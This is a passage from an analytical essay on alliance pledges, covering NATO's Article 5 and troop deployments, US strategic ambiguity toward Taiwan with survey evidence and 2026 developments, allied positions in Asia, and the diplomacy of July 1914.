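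President Donald Trump issued the executive order on Qatar in October 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha. Its trigger is wider than NATO's because it covers critical infrastructure as well as territory. But it treats an attack on Qatar as a threat to American peace and security, whereas Article 5 treats an attack on an ally as an attack on the United States itself. The United States only has to take "appropriate" measures, in defense of its own interests as well as Qatar's. The order directs American officials to maintain joint contingency planning with Qatar, but the Senate never voted on the order, and any president can revoke it. It names no attacker, so on its face it covers another strike by Israel, a much closer American partner. A guarantor whose partners may fight each other has good reason to keep its response open.

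### Forces as a substitute for binding words

NATO's members could not remove the discretion from Article 5 without losing the US Senate's support, so they made that discretion harder to use, beginning with weapons and plans. Article 3 commits members to "mutual aid", and Time reported in 1949 that Acheson had told senators that once they approved the treaty they could not consistently refuse to help arm western Europe, though they could decide how much to send. Article 3, like Article 5, therefore imposed a duty but let members decide how much to do.

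At its first session in September 1949, the alliance's council set up a defence committee, with military bodies and five regional planning groups under it, as the communiqué in *Foundations of the Alliance and NATO* records. By 1 December the defence ministers had accepted a first strategic concept, without changing the substance of the military planners' draft, according to a State Department memorandum. A member that has agreed in peacetime which forces it will send, and where, can still refuse in a crisis, but refusing would wreck a plan its allies depend on.

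When a senator asked in 1949 whether the treaty would mean sending substantial numbers of American troops to Europe, Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'No'". But after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, western governments feared a similar attack in Europe. By the end of the year NATO had an American supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, and President Harry Truman was preparing to send four more divisions. The Senate approved them in April 1951 after three months of debate, and asked Truman to seek its consent before sending more.

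Britain went further and put its deployment into a treaty. In 1954, when the Brussels Treaty members admitted West Germany and Italy, Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the Continent and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of the members, except in an acute emergency overseas. Allies can check a promise about where forces will be in peacetime more easily than one about what they will do in a war, and they can spot a breach before anyone attacks.

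Stationing troops on a partner's territory does not change a government's legal discretion, but it makes staying out of a war harder, because an attack on the partner will probably kill the government's own soldiers. Schelling made this point about the American troops in Berlin. They could not have stopped a Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out. Allies understood this even before the First World War, when a British general reportedly asked the French commander Ferdinand Foch how many British soldiers he would need. Foch answered that one would be enough, and that he would make sure the man was killed.

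The objection, implied in Foch's joke, is that a partner holding its guarantor's soldiers as hostages has less reason to be careful. The troops' location makes some difference. A brigade in Lithuania would be in the path of a Russian invasion, but its presence doesn't commit anyone to support a Lithuanian incursion across the border. If Russia retaliated against Lithuania, however, the brigade would be under fire regardless of who started the fighting.

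Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that a token force often fails to deter, because an attacker can seize what it wants quickly and the guarantor may decide against a larger war even after losing soldiers. They recommended forces big enough to affect the fighting. NATO has moved in this direction on its eastern border. It placed multinational battlegroups of around a thousand soldiers each in Poland and the Baltic states in 2017, and Germany has since been building up a full brigade in Lithuania.

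Joint command can create a fear of entrapment. In February 1966 French president Charles de Gaulle argued that American conflicts elsewhere could spread to Europe and that an integrated command would involve France automatically. He took French forces out of the command and had allied troops leave the country, but kept France in the treaty. He evidently thought the wording of Article 5 left France enough freedom to decide whether to fight, but that the headquarters and bases limited that freedom too much.

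He may have overestimated how tightly a joint command binds allies. In June 1999, after the Kosovo war, NATO's American commander, Wesley Clark, wanted allied troops to block the runways at Pristina airport, which Russian soldiers had just occupied. The British general there, Mike Jackson, refused, telling Clark that he would not start the Third World War for him. The British government backed Jackson, and the allies settled the matter by negotiation.

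### Token replies and the price of American entry

Critics often complain that a member could respond to an invasion with token aid, such as a shipment of blankets, and claim to have met its duty under Article 5. Allies would have little basis in the text to object, provided the member could plausibly claim that it deemed the aid sufficient. Glennon suggests that a member might even do nothing without breaching its narrow legal duty, though it would be breaking its political promise. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "will assist", but in practice token aid differs little from none.

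Delay may be the more realistic danger. In 2001 the allies took three weeks to settle where the September 11 attacks had come from. In war games that RAND published in 2016, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals within 60 hours. NATO has more troops in the region now, and Finland and Sweden have joined, but the fighting could still be over before a government that wanted more facts decided how to respond.

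Glennon accepts that deterrence works best when punishment is swift and certain, and that the treaty gives up some of both. He defends it by arguing that a promise without options would almost certainly have failed in the Senate, which had rejected the League of Nations covenant in 1919 partly because opponents thought it could commit the country to war without the consent of the House of Representatives. The 1949 treaty passed with 18 votes to spare, but this doesn't show that a firmer text would have passed, because those senators were voting for the loose text after Acheson and Connally had assured them it was loose. The February records show that the two men who could deliver the votes objected to the firmer version. On this evidence, the United States probably would not have joined without some discretion in the treaty, though slightly less might have been enough.

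This discretion also gives members time to investigate before they respond. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. President Volodymyr Zelensky called it a Russian attack on collective security. Poland and its allies waited, and soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. No plausible treaty would have led to war over one explosion, but the discretion meant that no member had to choose between responding hastily and breaking a promise.

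Discretionary wording in a treaty protects a guarantor from its allies better than from its own leaders. Glennon notes that the Johnson administration claimed in 1966 that the treaty behind SEATO, an American-led alliance in south-east Asia, committed the United States to defend South Vietnam, even though every American defence treaty of the period contained wording to show that military action was optional. A president could cite the treaty as an obligation or cite its loopholes, depending on whether he wanted to fight. Congress responded in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which bars presidents from inferring authority to use force from a treaty unless legislation specifically grants it. A drafter who fears this kind of self-entrapment needs a rule in domestic law, because the partner has no reason to enforce one.

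### Article 5 at the end of 2026

Trump has repeatedly loosened the pledge without changing its text. On his way to NATO's summit in The Hague in June 2025, he told reporters that there were "numerous definitions" of Article 5, then joined the other leaders in calling their commitment "ironclad". The pattern continued in May 2026, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio questioned the alliance's relevance after important allies declined to support the American operation against Iran (Noury, 2026, *Rubio ratchets up pressure on NATO at key summit*). Article 5 did not oblige them to, since it covers attacks on members within the treaty area, not wars that a member begins in the Middle East. American senators had wanted these limits to keep the United States out of Europe's wars, but in this case the limits protected European allies from entrapment.

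Before the Ankara summit that July, Euronews' *NATO to reaffirm iron-clad commitment to Article 5 at Ankara summit* (2026) described a document in which all 32 members, including the United States, remained committed to collective defence. Trump then met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, in Florida on 25 November. Their joint statement, as Trump (2026) posted it the next morning, covers the wars in Ukraine and Iran, defence spending and new weapons factories, but not Article 5. Allied observers noticed its lack of substance, and the headline of a Danish report, Dalhoff's *Efter Nato-møde hjemme hos Donald Trump* (2026), included the verdict "toothless".

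Trump's version of that statement asked both Russia and Ukraine to avoid actions that might expand the war. The White House text quoted in *Trump and Rutte call on Russia to not escalate war in Ukraine* (Quell, 2026) had stressed the importance of Russia avoiding such actions.

Four days after the Florida meeting, Trump spoke by phone to Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki. Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал Польше защиту в рамках НАТО после падения ракет* (2026) linked the call to recent missile falls. Ancsy's *Donald Trump megerősítette országa elkötelezettségét Lengyelország biztonsága iránt* (2026) relayed the Polish side's account, in which Trump reaffirmed Article 5 and told Nawrocki that Poland was safe and would remain so. The two also discussed American forces in Poland, where Warsaw hopes for a permanent base. But when a reporter asked Trump on 2 December whether he was ready to defend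 NATO under Article 5, he would not say. RIA Novosti's *Трамп не стал давать гарантий защиты НАТО* (2026) and UNN's *Чи вступлять США у війну з рф у разі нападу* (2026), from agencies on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, reported that he talked instead about the allies' military spending.

An answer like this makes a discretionary pledge almost ambiguous. The treaty lets the United States choose its response, but an ally listening to Trump can't be sure there will be one. The doubt is also poorly suited to preventing entrapment, because an ally that hears it as a demand for money can satisfy Trump by buying more weapons, however rashly it behaves towards Russia.

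Allies have begun to take their own precautions. Poland's pursuit of a base follows the logic of the 1950s. Zakharova's *Трамп не дал прямого ответа на вопрос о готовности защищать страны НАТО* (2026) cites the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, as saying that the EU is preparing its own instrument for attacks too small to trigger Article 5. But the American forces that make Article 5's loose wording credible are in question. Semblen's *Rubio attends NATO foreign ministers' meeting in Brussels* (2026), a digest of news coverage, reports that on 2 December Rubio told allies that Washington had not finished reviewing its deployments in Europe and promised them "no surprises".

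At the same meeting, Poland asked its allies to consider shooting down Russian missiles and drones that threaten NATO territory. According to PBS News' *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns* (2026), Rubio warned against letting the war spread, but said that any country under fire had the right to shoot a missile down and that doing so over Ukraine would require coordination with Ukraine. Lithuania's foreign minister thought it natural to consider the idea, while Germany's wanted NATO to defend every inch of its territory, "not more and not less". Rutte said there was no consensus.

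Article 6 treats two versions of the Polish proposal differently. If a Polish battery on Polish soil shot down a missile over Ukraine and Russia bombed the battery, the attack would be on a member's territory and Article 5 would apply, even for allies that had opposed the shot. If Russia shot down a Polish aircraft over Ukraine, the attack would be outside the area that Article 6 covers. Allies that want to help Poland without being drawn into the war might therefore prefer that it use aircraft instead of ground batteries, although this would put pilots at risk.

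## Leaving the pledge unstated: the United States and Taiwan

Every NATO member promised to respond to an attack on another member, though each may choose how. The United States has had no such obligation to Taiwan since 1 January 1980, when its 1954 defence treaty with the Nationalists ended. A year earlier, President Jimmy Carter had recognised the People's Republic as the government of China and given notice that he would end the treaty. Congress thought his bill to replace the treaty did too little for Taiwan's security, so it rewrote the bill and passed the law that still governs US relations with Taiwan.

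### What the Taiwan Relations Act promises

The firmest commitment in the U.S. Congress' *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979) is that the United States "will make available" enough defensive arms for Taiwan to maintain "a sufficient self-defense capability". The president and Congress decide how much is enough, "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". The Act sets no delivery dates, so a president who dislikes a sale can delay it without openly refusing.

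The Act is much looser about what happens if China attacks. Any effort to settle Taiwan's future "by other than peaceful means", including boycotts and embargoes, would be of "grave concern" to the United States. The United States must keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against Taiwan, but the Act does not oblige it to use that capacity. If a danger arises, the president must promptly inform Congress, and the two "shall determine, in accordance with constitutional processes, appropriate action", which could be no more than a protest.

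The Act's trigger is wider than NATO's because an embargo would count even without an armed attack. Congress did not exclude attacks that Taiwan provoked, and the Act doesn't mention a declaration of independence. Its definition of Taiwan includes the main island and the Pescadores but doesn't name Quemoy, which Taiwan still governs, so the gap that Dulles left in 1954 remains. Because the Act is an American law and not a treaty, Congress can change it without Taipei's consent.

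Lee (2023), in *Dispatch from Taiwan*, attributes this wording to Congress's experience of Vietnam. On this account, members didn't want to give a president another open-ended authorization to send forces to Asia, so they kept a share in the decision. In *Small Wars Journal*, a critic of the phrase "strategic ambiguity" describes it as an informal shorthand from the mid-1990s, not a formal policy. The theory that keeping both sides guessing deters them may be right, but people attached it to the Act years after Congress wrote it.

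### How silence is meant to restrain both sides

Leaving the pledge unstated is meant to produce the dual deterrence described earlier. The chance of meeting American forces should discourage Beijing from invading, and the chance of getting no help should discourage Taipei from declaring independence. Taiwan already has its own army, currency and elected government, but its constitution is still that of the Republic of China. Beijing treats a formal break as a cause for war, and its 2005 Anti-Secession Law authorises "non-peaceful means" to prevent one.

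Washington has said fairly plainly that Beijing and Taipei must settle their dispute peacefully and that it does not support Taiwanese independence. It leaves unstated only whether it would fight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* describes how observers have taken the American position to imply some commitment to intervene, at least if China invaded and Washington blamed Beijing rather than Taipei. Read that way, the policy resembles the combined pledge in the earlier toy model, which offers a fair chance of help after an unprovoked attack and a much smaller chance after a provoked one.

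Nobody can prove that the policy works. China hasn't invaded and Taiwan hasn't declared independence, but China lacked the means to invade for most of this period, and Taiwan had reason to fear the Chinese army whatever Washington did. Johnston, Tsai and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity* that without records of decisions in Beijing and Taipei, it is hard to tell whether American ambiguity deterred either government.

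### How presidents have adjusted the doubt

American presidents have raised or lowered each side's expectations without changing the law. Yuan-kang Wang's *Taiwan Public Opinion on Cross-Strait Security Issues* treats the years from 1995 to 2008 as the policy's main test. In 1995 Washington let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his alma mater, Cornell University, and China responded with missile tests near Taiwan. That November Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defense, told Chinese officials that neither they nor Washington knew what the United States would do in a war, because that would depend on the circumstances.

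China fired more missiles in March 1996, as Taiwan prepared for its first direct presidential election. President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. American officials also met Lee's national security adviser privately in New York and warned him against provoking Beijing. Clinton made intervention look more likely to China and reminded Taiwan that American support had limits, without promising either side anything. Sending carriers would be riskier now, because China has since built submarines and missiles that can threaten them far from its coast.

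In April 2001 an interviewer asked President George W. Bush whether the United States was obliged to defend Taiwan. Bush said it was, and that he would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. Later that day he added that a declaration of independence was not part of the American one-China policy, and officials denied that anything had changed.

By 2003 Bush was more worried about Taipei. President Chen Shui-bian planned a referendum on China's missiles for the same day as the March 2004 election. In December, with the Chinese premier Wen Jiabao beside him, Bush said that he opposed any unilateral change to the status quo and that Chen's words and actions suggested he might attempt one. Chen softened the referendum questions but went ahead. In 2008 his government held another referendum, on joining the United Nations under the name Taiwan, despite further American objections. Both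 referendums failed because too few people voted. The rebukes may have persuaded some voters that the referendums were dangerous, but didn't stop Chen from holding them.

ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs. Clarity* counts four occasions on which President Joe Biden said that the United States would intervene. After each, officials said that the policy was unchanged. In one of these interviews, in September 2022, Biden also said that Taiwan would make its own judgement about independence and that he was not encouraging it. That remark loosened the restraint on Taipei while he was strengthening the threat to Beijing. Lee describes the result as written ambiguity and verbal clarity, and cites the analysts Bonnie Glaser and Zack Cooper, who called it "strategic confusion".

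Taiwanese citizens seem to take such remarks seriously. In a survey cited in the Network for Strategic Analysis' *The Risks of Ambiguity*, 62 per cent said that a public commitment by the American president made intervention more likely, while 56.1 per cent said the same of arms sales. A president's loose remark in an interview may therefore change the pledge about as much as an arms sale does.

### The case for keeping ambiguity

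"Avoiding War Over Taiwan", a 2022 analysis signed by fourteen experts on US-China relations, argued that Chinese political and military leaders already "fully expect and plan for US intervention" (Taipei Times, 2022). If so, Beijing would learn little from an open promise to intervene. The signatories thought that a formal change of policy would weaken deterrence.

A promise to defend Taiwan could provoke an attack by persuading Chinese leaders that time is against them. It would look like the first step toward restoring the old alliance, and Beijing might decide to act before American troops and bases followed. Lee, who is sceptical of other arguments for ambiguity, regards this as a major concern that surveys of Taiwanese opinion can't settle. Silence also lets Washington respond differently to an embargo, the seizure of Quemoy and a full invasion, without saying in advance which of them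 it would go to war over.

American opinion gives presidents another reason to be vague, since a firm promise would commit a public that is divided or unsure about defending Taiwan. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, 76 per cent of Taiwanese but only 38 per cent of Americans support a US commitment to defend Taiwan from invasion. In a 2023 poll that Glaser (2025) cited in Senate testimony, 37 per cent of Americans favoured defending Taiwan with force, 22 per cent were opposed, and 41 per cent said they didn't know enough to answer.

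This position assumes that Beijing's doubts about American help are already small enough to deter it, and that Taipei would be less careful without doubts of its own. Changes in the military balance have made the assumption about Beijing less safe. Raymond Kuo of RAND argues, as reported by Taiwan News, that ambiguity needs a guarantor with "decisive military power" over both sides. This fits Benson's point that a stronger guarantor can deter with a looser promise, and the American advantage over China has shrunk. The Brookings policy brief *A strategy for staying out* draws a different conclusion from the same change. It points out that a commitment to Taiwan was a small burden for the United States in 1979 and could now be a very large one, which is a reason to stay out of the war altogether.

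### The case for an outright promise

Another brief in the same Brookings series argues for telling Beijing that the United States would fight. It describes ambiguity as a bargain suited to the early 1980s, when China was a partner against the Soviet Union and couldn't have crossed the strait in force. China now has the world's largest navy and regularly rehearses blockades and attacks. To deter it, the United States has to convince Chinese leaders that it is able and willing to stop them, and ambiguity casts doubt on its willingness. The brief adds that authoritarian governments already tend to think democracies are weak.

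A promise would also make preparation easier. American and Taiwanese forces could plan in detail how to fight together, which is awkward while the United States won't say whether it would fight. Presidents would have to explain to voters why Taiwan matters, which might reduce the number who don't know. Supporters quoted by ChinaTalk add that weakening a declared commitment would hurt a future president politically, and that Japan, Australia and others might follow with their own promises.

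This argument assumes that Beijing doubts American will, that words can reduce the doubt, and that the promise would not make Taipei reckless. Supporters can point out that Taiwanese voters have rarely rewarded talk of formal independence, and that Taiwan would suffer the first and worst damage in any war. In the toy model, the partner's loss L may be large even when the guarantor fights beside it, so provoking a war would be a bad gamble at any p.

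Few supporters want an unlimited promise, however. The Brookings brief proposes keeping the one-China policy and defending Taiwan against "aggression", and describes the result as a more credible "conditional commitment". John Bolton, a former national security adviser, has gone further and proposed stationing American troops on the island in peacetime. Such a force might give Beijing a reason to attack early, which is what the fourteen experts' side fears.

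### The case for a conditional promise

A third group would promise to defend Taiwan only if it had not changed the status quo. An article in Taiwan News calls this "dual clarity". Washington would state that it opposed any unilateral declaration of independence and that it would respond decisively if Beijing used force. Taiwan would know that it would get help if it kept the status quo, and Beijing would have a clearer assurance that American protection did not extend to a bid for independence. Myerson described this advantage of conditional pledges over vague ones in general terms.

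The proposal assumes that Beijing fears Taiwanese independence most. The assurance gives Chinese leaders a good reason to wait if they are content to do so as long as Taiwan doesn't break away. If they have decided to compel unification, the assurance means little to them, and only the threat of American force would matter. The proposal also assumes that Taipei can tell which acts would lose it protection, which is difficult. According to Lee, President Lai Ching-te holds that Taiwan is already a sovereign and independent country called the Republic of China and so has no need to declare independence. It is unclear whether a new constitution, a change of name or a referendum on either would count as changing the status quo, and Beijing would have every reason to say that it did.

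The Heritage Foundation's *Should the USA Maintain Its Policy of Strategic Ambiguity Towards Taiwan?* (2024) rejects a promise to defend Taiwan only against unprovoked attacks as contrary to American interests. At least two good reasons support this objection. First, Beijing could claim that Taiwan had broken a public condition, whereas ambiguity leaves no stated condition to dispute. Second, Washington might be unable to stand aside even if Taiwan did break the condition, because doing so would let China capture a democracy of more than 23 million people and most of the world's advanced chip factories. Taipei might therefore doubt that Washington would enforce the condition.

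### What surveys suggest about Taiwan's caution

Johnston and colleagues tested the likely effects of a firmer promise with two survey experiments on random samples of Taiwan's population. In November 2019 they randomly assigned each respondent one of six scenarios of a Chinese attack. Taiwan had declared independence in half of the scenarios, and the United States either stayed neutral, hesitated or came to Taiwan's defence. Respondents rated their willingness to fight on a ten-point scale. They were more willing when American help was certain and less willing when Taiwan had declared independence, so the public seemed to apply something like the condition in the dual-clarity proposal.

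In the November 2020 experiment, about 39 per cent of respondents said they were somewhat or very likely to support independence when American help was uncertain, compared with about 47 per cent when it was certain. Johnston and colleagues concluded that a promise to defend Taiwan would have to be clearly and credibly conditional. A reply in War on the Rocks argued that the same results support clarity, because a public more willing to fight is harder to conquer.

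The eight-point rise is weaker evidence of moral hazard than it looks. The question concerned support for independence after China had used force, when the war that ambiguity is meant to prevent would already have begun. People might support independence then but oppose it in peacetime. The result also measures what citizens would favour, but a president deciding whether to risk a war would also hear from generals, business leaders and US officials.

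Lee and three colleagues examined the restraining effect of ambiguity more directly, in a survey sponsored by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. If ambiguity were holding Taiwan back, most people would want independence but expect no US help after a unilateral declaration. But 43 per cent thought the United States would intervene even if Taiwan changed the status quo first, and the vast majority still preferred the status quo. Expectations of US help depended on how credible people thought the United States was in general, not on which side had moved first. Lee concludes that Taiwan's caution comes from its own preferences.

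That is a serious problem for the usual defence of ambiguity, though the survey can't show where the preference came from. Decades of Chinese threats and American warnings may have led people to prefer the status quo. A single determined president, elected for other reasons, could also test the policy as Chen did. Still, if Lee is right, a firmer promise carries less risk of entrapment than supporters of ambiguity believe.

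Other results suggest that the wording of American policy matters less to Taiwanese opinion than either side of the debate assumes. In a 2026 survey of 1,206 people, reported in the Taipei Times (2026), about 60 per cent said they would resist a Chinese attack "at all costs" without American military intervention. The figure fell by about two points when the question assumed American involvement, whereas Johnston and colleagues had found that American help raised people's willingness to fight. A survey experiment by Austin Horng-En Wang and others also gives the conditional option some support. According to a summary from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, dual clarity affected Taiwanese respondents much as ambiguity did, and might leave them with less uncertainty. If that holds outside a survey, Washington could tell Taiwan more and still restrain it as well as it does through ambiguity.

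### What Chinese planners expect

No comparable survey exists for the people who would order an invasion, so researchers rely on Chinese military writing. In *Taming the Hegemon*, a study for the US National Defense University, Wuthnow finds that analysts in the People's Liberation Army assume American forces will intervene in a war over Taiwan, possibly with strikes on the mainland. They have held this view for decades, even as they came to see the United States as a declining power.

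The finding only partly supports the fourteen experts. Wuthnow attributes the assumption to prudent planning, and any competent staff prepares for the strongest enemy it might face. A general can plan for American intervention while giving it a one-in-three chance. The political leaders who decide on war need to estimate that probability, and the planning documents don't show their estimate.

American intelligence agencies also seem to think Beijing is unsure whether the United States would intervene. In March 2026 they reported that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and wanted to control Taiwan without force, according to Defense News' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). TaiwanPlus' *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027* adds that the agencies listed the prospect of American intervention among the main factors in the timing of any attack, along with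 Chinese military readiness and Taiwanese politics. If Chinese leaders took intervention for granted, news about American intentions would not affect their timing.

An outright American promise to defend Taiwan could also change how a war began. Chinese commanders would have a strong reason to open with missile strikes on American bases in Japan and Guam if they were sure the United States would fight, but a reason to leave those bases alone if they thought it might stay out. The promise might therefore make a war less likely but worse for American forces if it came.

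### Whether Washington will act and whether it cares

President Donald Trump has mostly refused to say what he would do, which on its face is the traditional policy. Asked around the time of his May 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing whether the United States would defend Taiwan, he replied that only he knew. He said Xi had asked too, and that he had told Xi he didn't talk about it. He also gave a blunt version of Bush's warning to Chen, complaining on Fox News that Taiwan was "going independent" because it expected American backing and that he didn't want to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war.

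His remarks about arms were a bigger departure. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recounts that he was holding a $14 billion package "in abeyance" and called it a "good negotiating chip" with China. He had discussed arms sales with Xi, although the Reagan administration had assured Taiwan in 1982, in one of the Six Assurances, that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about them. He dismissed that assurance as a long way in the past. Using the sale as a bargaining chip also seems to conflict with the Taiwan Relations Act, under which Taiwan's needs are supposed to be the only consideration.

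Officials insisted over the following months that nothing had changed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that forcing unification would be a "terrible mistake". In June the diplomat Michael DeSombre said that Trump supported the Six Assurances but gave no date for the arms sale (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). When Xi visited the White House in September, the two leaders did not discuss Taiwan in detail, according to *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026). The American ambassador in Beijing, David Perdue, then said that policy had not changed, including on the Act (The Jerusalem Post, *Taipei official*). At the start of December 2026, the written policy was still the one Congress passed in 1979.

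Critics are less worried about Trump's silence than about the reason for it. The traditional policy left uncertain what Washington would do in a particular crisis, but everyone could assume that Taiwan's security mattered to the United States. If Taiwan is something to trade, that assumption is in doubt. Messingschlager (2026) argues in *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* that treating commitments as renegotiable bargains can speed up arms deliveries in the short run but makes the threat to punish an attack volatile. In October, former American officials warned that a transactional policy was endangering the region, and a former commander said that the United States had "not been in a weaker position in the western Pacific" (The Star, *Washington's transactional Taiwan policy puts Indo-Pacific at risk, ex-US officials warn*, 2026).

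The toy model shows why the difference matters. Suppose a guarantor that cares would fight with a probability of 0.8 after an unprovoked attack and 0.2 after a provoked one. With the original numbers, the rival holds back if it expects at least 0.4 in the first case, and the partner holds back if it expects at most 0.7 in the second, so both do. Now suppose both come to think there is only a 40 per cent chance that the guarantor cares, and that it will never fight if it doesn't. The probabilities fall to 0.32 and 0.08, so the rival is no longer deterred. The partner was already restrained, so the added doubt only gives it another reason to feel abandoned.

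Taiwan's conduct doesn't cause this kind of doubt, so Taiwan can't remove it by behaving well. Beijing can try to increase it by offering Washington something Washington wants more, such as a trade deal. A guarantor that wants to stay ambiguous about fighting therefore has to make its interest in the outcome fairly plain, and arms deliveries are one of the few ways to show that interest without promising anything.

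Taiwanese opinion had shifted before the Beijing summit. The Strategist reported that by October 2025 the most common view was that the American president was able but unwilling to defend Taiwan. In an April 2026 poll described in The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026), 57 per cent did not believe that the United States would send troops, and less than a quarter thought it would help militarily. Asked whether American forces could provide timely and effective help, 55.6 per cent said no and 31.5 per cent said yes. People therefore doubted American ability as well as will, and the war with Iran has since given them more reason to, because it used up weapons that the United States would need in the Pacific.

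This doubt doesn't necessarily make Taiwan more cautious in the way ambiguity is meant to. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks it strengthens Taiwanese who favour accommodating China, among them Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the opposition Kuomintang and met Xi in April. Snyder's account of abandonment predicts this. The institute also advises against reading too much into Trump's words, because he often doesn't act on them, and notes that Congress and most working officials still support Taiwan. His administration had also approved about $11 billion in arms sales as recently as December 2025. But Chinese leaders have to judge Trump's own intentions, and in a sudden crisis he would decide before Congress could.

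### How South Korea, Japan and Australia word their positions

The United States would probably fight a war over Taiwan from bases in allied countries, so its allies also risk entrapment. None has promised to defend Taiwan, and each has worded its position so that its own government can decide whether to take part.

Japan has come closest to a commitment. Laws passed in 2015 let it use force to defend another country in a "survival-threatening situation", meaning an attack on a close partner that also endangers Japan's existence. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could amount to one. The American Conservative reported that the remark caused a severe diplomatic row, and China's foreign minister said she had "crossed a red line". Yet she described a condition about Japan's safety, which a Japanese government would judge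 at the time, and which would apply whether or not Taiwan had provoked the attack. Japan also has a right to prior consultation before American forces fly combat missions from its bases. If China bombed those bases first, the consultation would hardly matter, because Japan itself would be under attack.

South Korea has been the most guarded. In a 2006 joint statement with Washington, it accepted that American forces on its soil might need to operate elsewhere, and in return Washington respected its position that it would not join a regional conflict against the will of the Korean people. Since 2021 the two countries' joint statements have often mentioned peace in the Taiwan Strait, but South Korea has not promised in them to defend Taiwan. When a reporter asked Lee Jae-myung in 2025, shortly before his election as president, whether he would help Taiwan in a war, he said he would think about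 the answer when aliens were about to invade the Earth. South Korean governments have a practical reason to be cautious, because North Korea might take advantage if American or South Korean forces were busy elsewhere.

Australia's 1951 treaty with the United States doesn't cover Taiwan, but it does cover attacks on either country's forces, ships and aircraft in the Pacific. It could therefore apply if China struck an American carrier there, although each government would act according to its own constitutional processes. In 2021 the defence minister, Peter Dutton, said it would be "inconceivable" for Australia not to support the United States if it chose to fight. The Labor government elected in 2022 has avoided such language. The Pentagon official Elbridge Colby later reportedly pressed Japan and Australia to explain what they would do in a war over Taiwan, although the United States had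 not told Taiwan what it would do itself. The Australian minister Pat Conroy responded in July 2025 that the government of the day would decide whether to send troops, and would not decide in advance.

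## Recognising when a guarded pledge is failing

A government that won't decide in advance whether to fight, like Australia's over Taiwan, depends on others to judge its intentions correctly. In July 1914 Britain had promised France and Russia so little that nobody could be sure what it would do. Germany, meanwhile, promised Austria-Hungary more than their treaty required. Both governments realised too late how others had understood them.

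### Germany's assurance to Austria-Hungary

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Leaders in Vienna wanted to punish Serbia but feared that Russia would defend it. The 1879 treaty obliged Germany to help if Russia attacked, but not to support an Austrian war against Serbia. On 5 and 6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told Vienna that Germany would support whatever it decided to do about Serbia, an assurance historians call the "blank cheque".

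In its own account of the crisis, the German government soon admitted that it had "permitted Austria a completely free hand in her action towards Serbia" and had known this might bring Russia into the war. Britain reprinted the account in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Collected Diplomatic Documents Relating to the Outbreak of the European War* (1915).

The assurance barely changed Germany's legal duty, because the treaty already covered Russian attacks, even provoked ones. But by giving it, Germany gave up its power to restrain Austria-Hungary. In 1913 Germany had refused to support Austria-Hungary in a Balkan crisis, and Austria-Hungary had backed down. In July 1914 the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, at first opposed an attack on Serbia, and German support helped change his mind.

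German officials urged Austria-Hungary to act quickly, and some thought a war with Russia would be easier to win then than in a few years. Austria-Hungary did not trick Germany, so the case is a poor example of entrapment, but it does show clearly how a private assurance can cancel the limits in a treaty.

### How each capital read Grey

Britain's agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 settled colonial disputes without promising military help. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, believed that Britain would have to support France in a war with Germany. But Spartacus Educational's *Edward Grey* quotes his memoirs, in which he recalled thinking it "very doubtful" that the Cabinet, Parliament and the country would agree, and expecting to resign if they didn't. He was vague partly as a strategy and partly because the government was divided.

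| Date | What London said or did | How others responded |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grey told the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain would not side with an aggressor | Bethmann Hollweg had already complained that the English were duping Lichnowsky |
| 24–25 July | Britain told Russia not to expect a promise to fight over Serbia | The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, kept asking for one, and Russia began military preparations without it |
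| 26–27 July | King George V spoke of neutrality to the Kaiser's brother, while the navy kept its main fleet together | The Kaiser treated the king's remark as a promise |
| 29 July | Grey warned Lichnowsky not to count on neutrality, but told the French ambassador, Paul Cambon, that Britain had not decided | Berlin believed the warning; Cambon did not object |
| 31 July | Grey again refused France a pledge, and asked France and Germany to respect Belgian neutrality | France agreed and Germany avoided answering |
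| 1 August | Lichnowsky mistook Grey's remarks for an offer of neutrality | The Kaiser briefly halted the advance in the west; Cambon, fearing that Britain would stay out, protested angrily |

Grey's statements on 29 July 1914 were consistent with each other. He told Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, that the friendly tone of their talks should not mislead him "into thinking that we should stand aside", but wouldn't say that Britain would intervene. He had earlier told Cambon, the French ambassador, that he would give this warning and that Britain had not made up its mind. One minister said the Cabinet had that day "decided not to decide". But Cambon now knew that Britain was warning Germany, and German critics later argued that telling him amounted to a promise to France.

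That evening, before Lichnowsky's report reached him, Bethmann Hollweg asked Britain to stay neutral. He offered to take no French territory in Europe, but would not promise the same for France's colonies. After reading the report, he telegraphed Vienna in the early hours of 30 July, urging it to accept mediation and warning that Germany would not let Austria-Hungary drag it into a world war while ignoring German advice. Austria-Hungary, which had declared war on Serbia two days before, continued the war.

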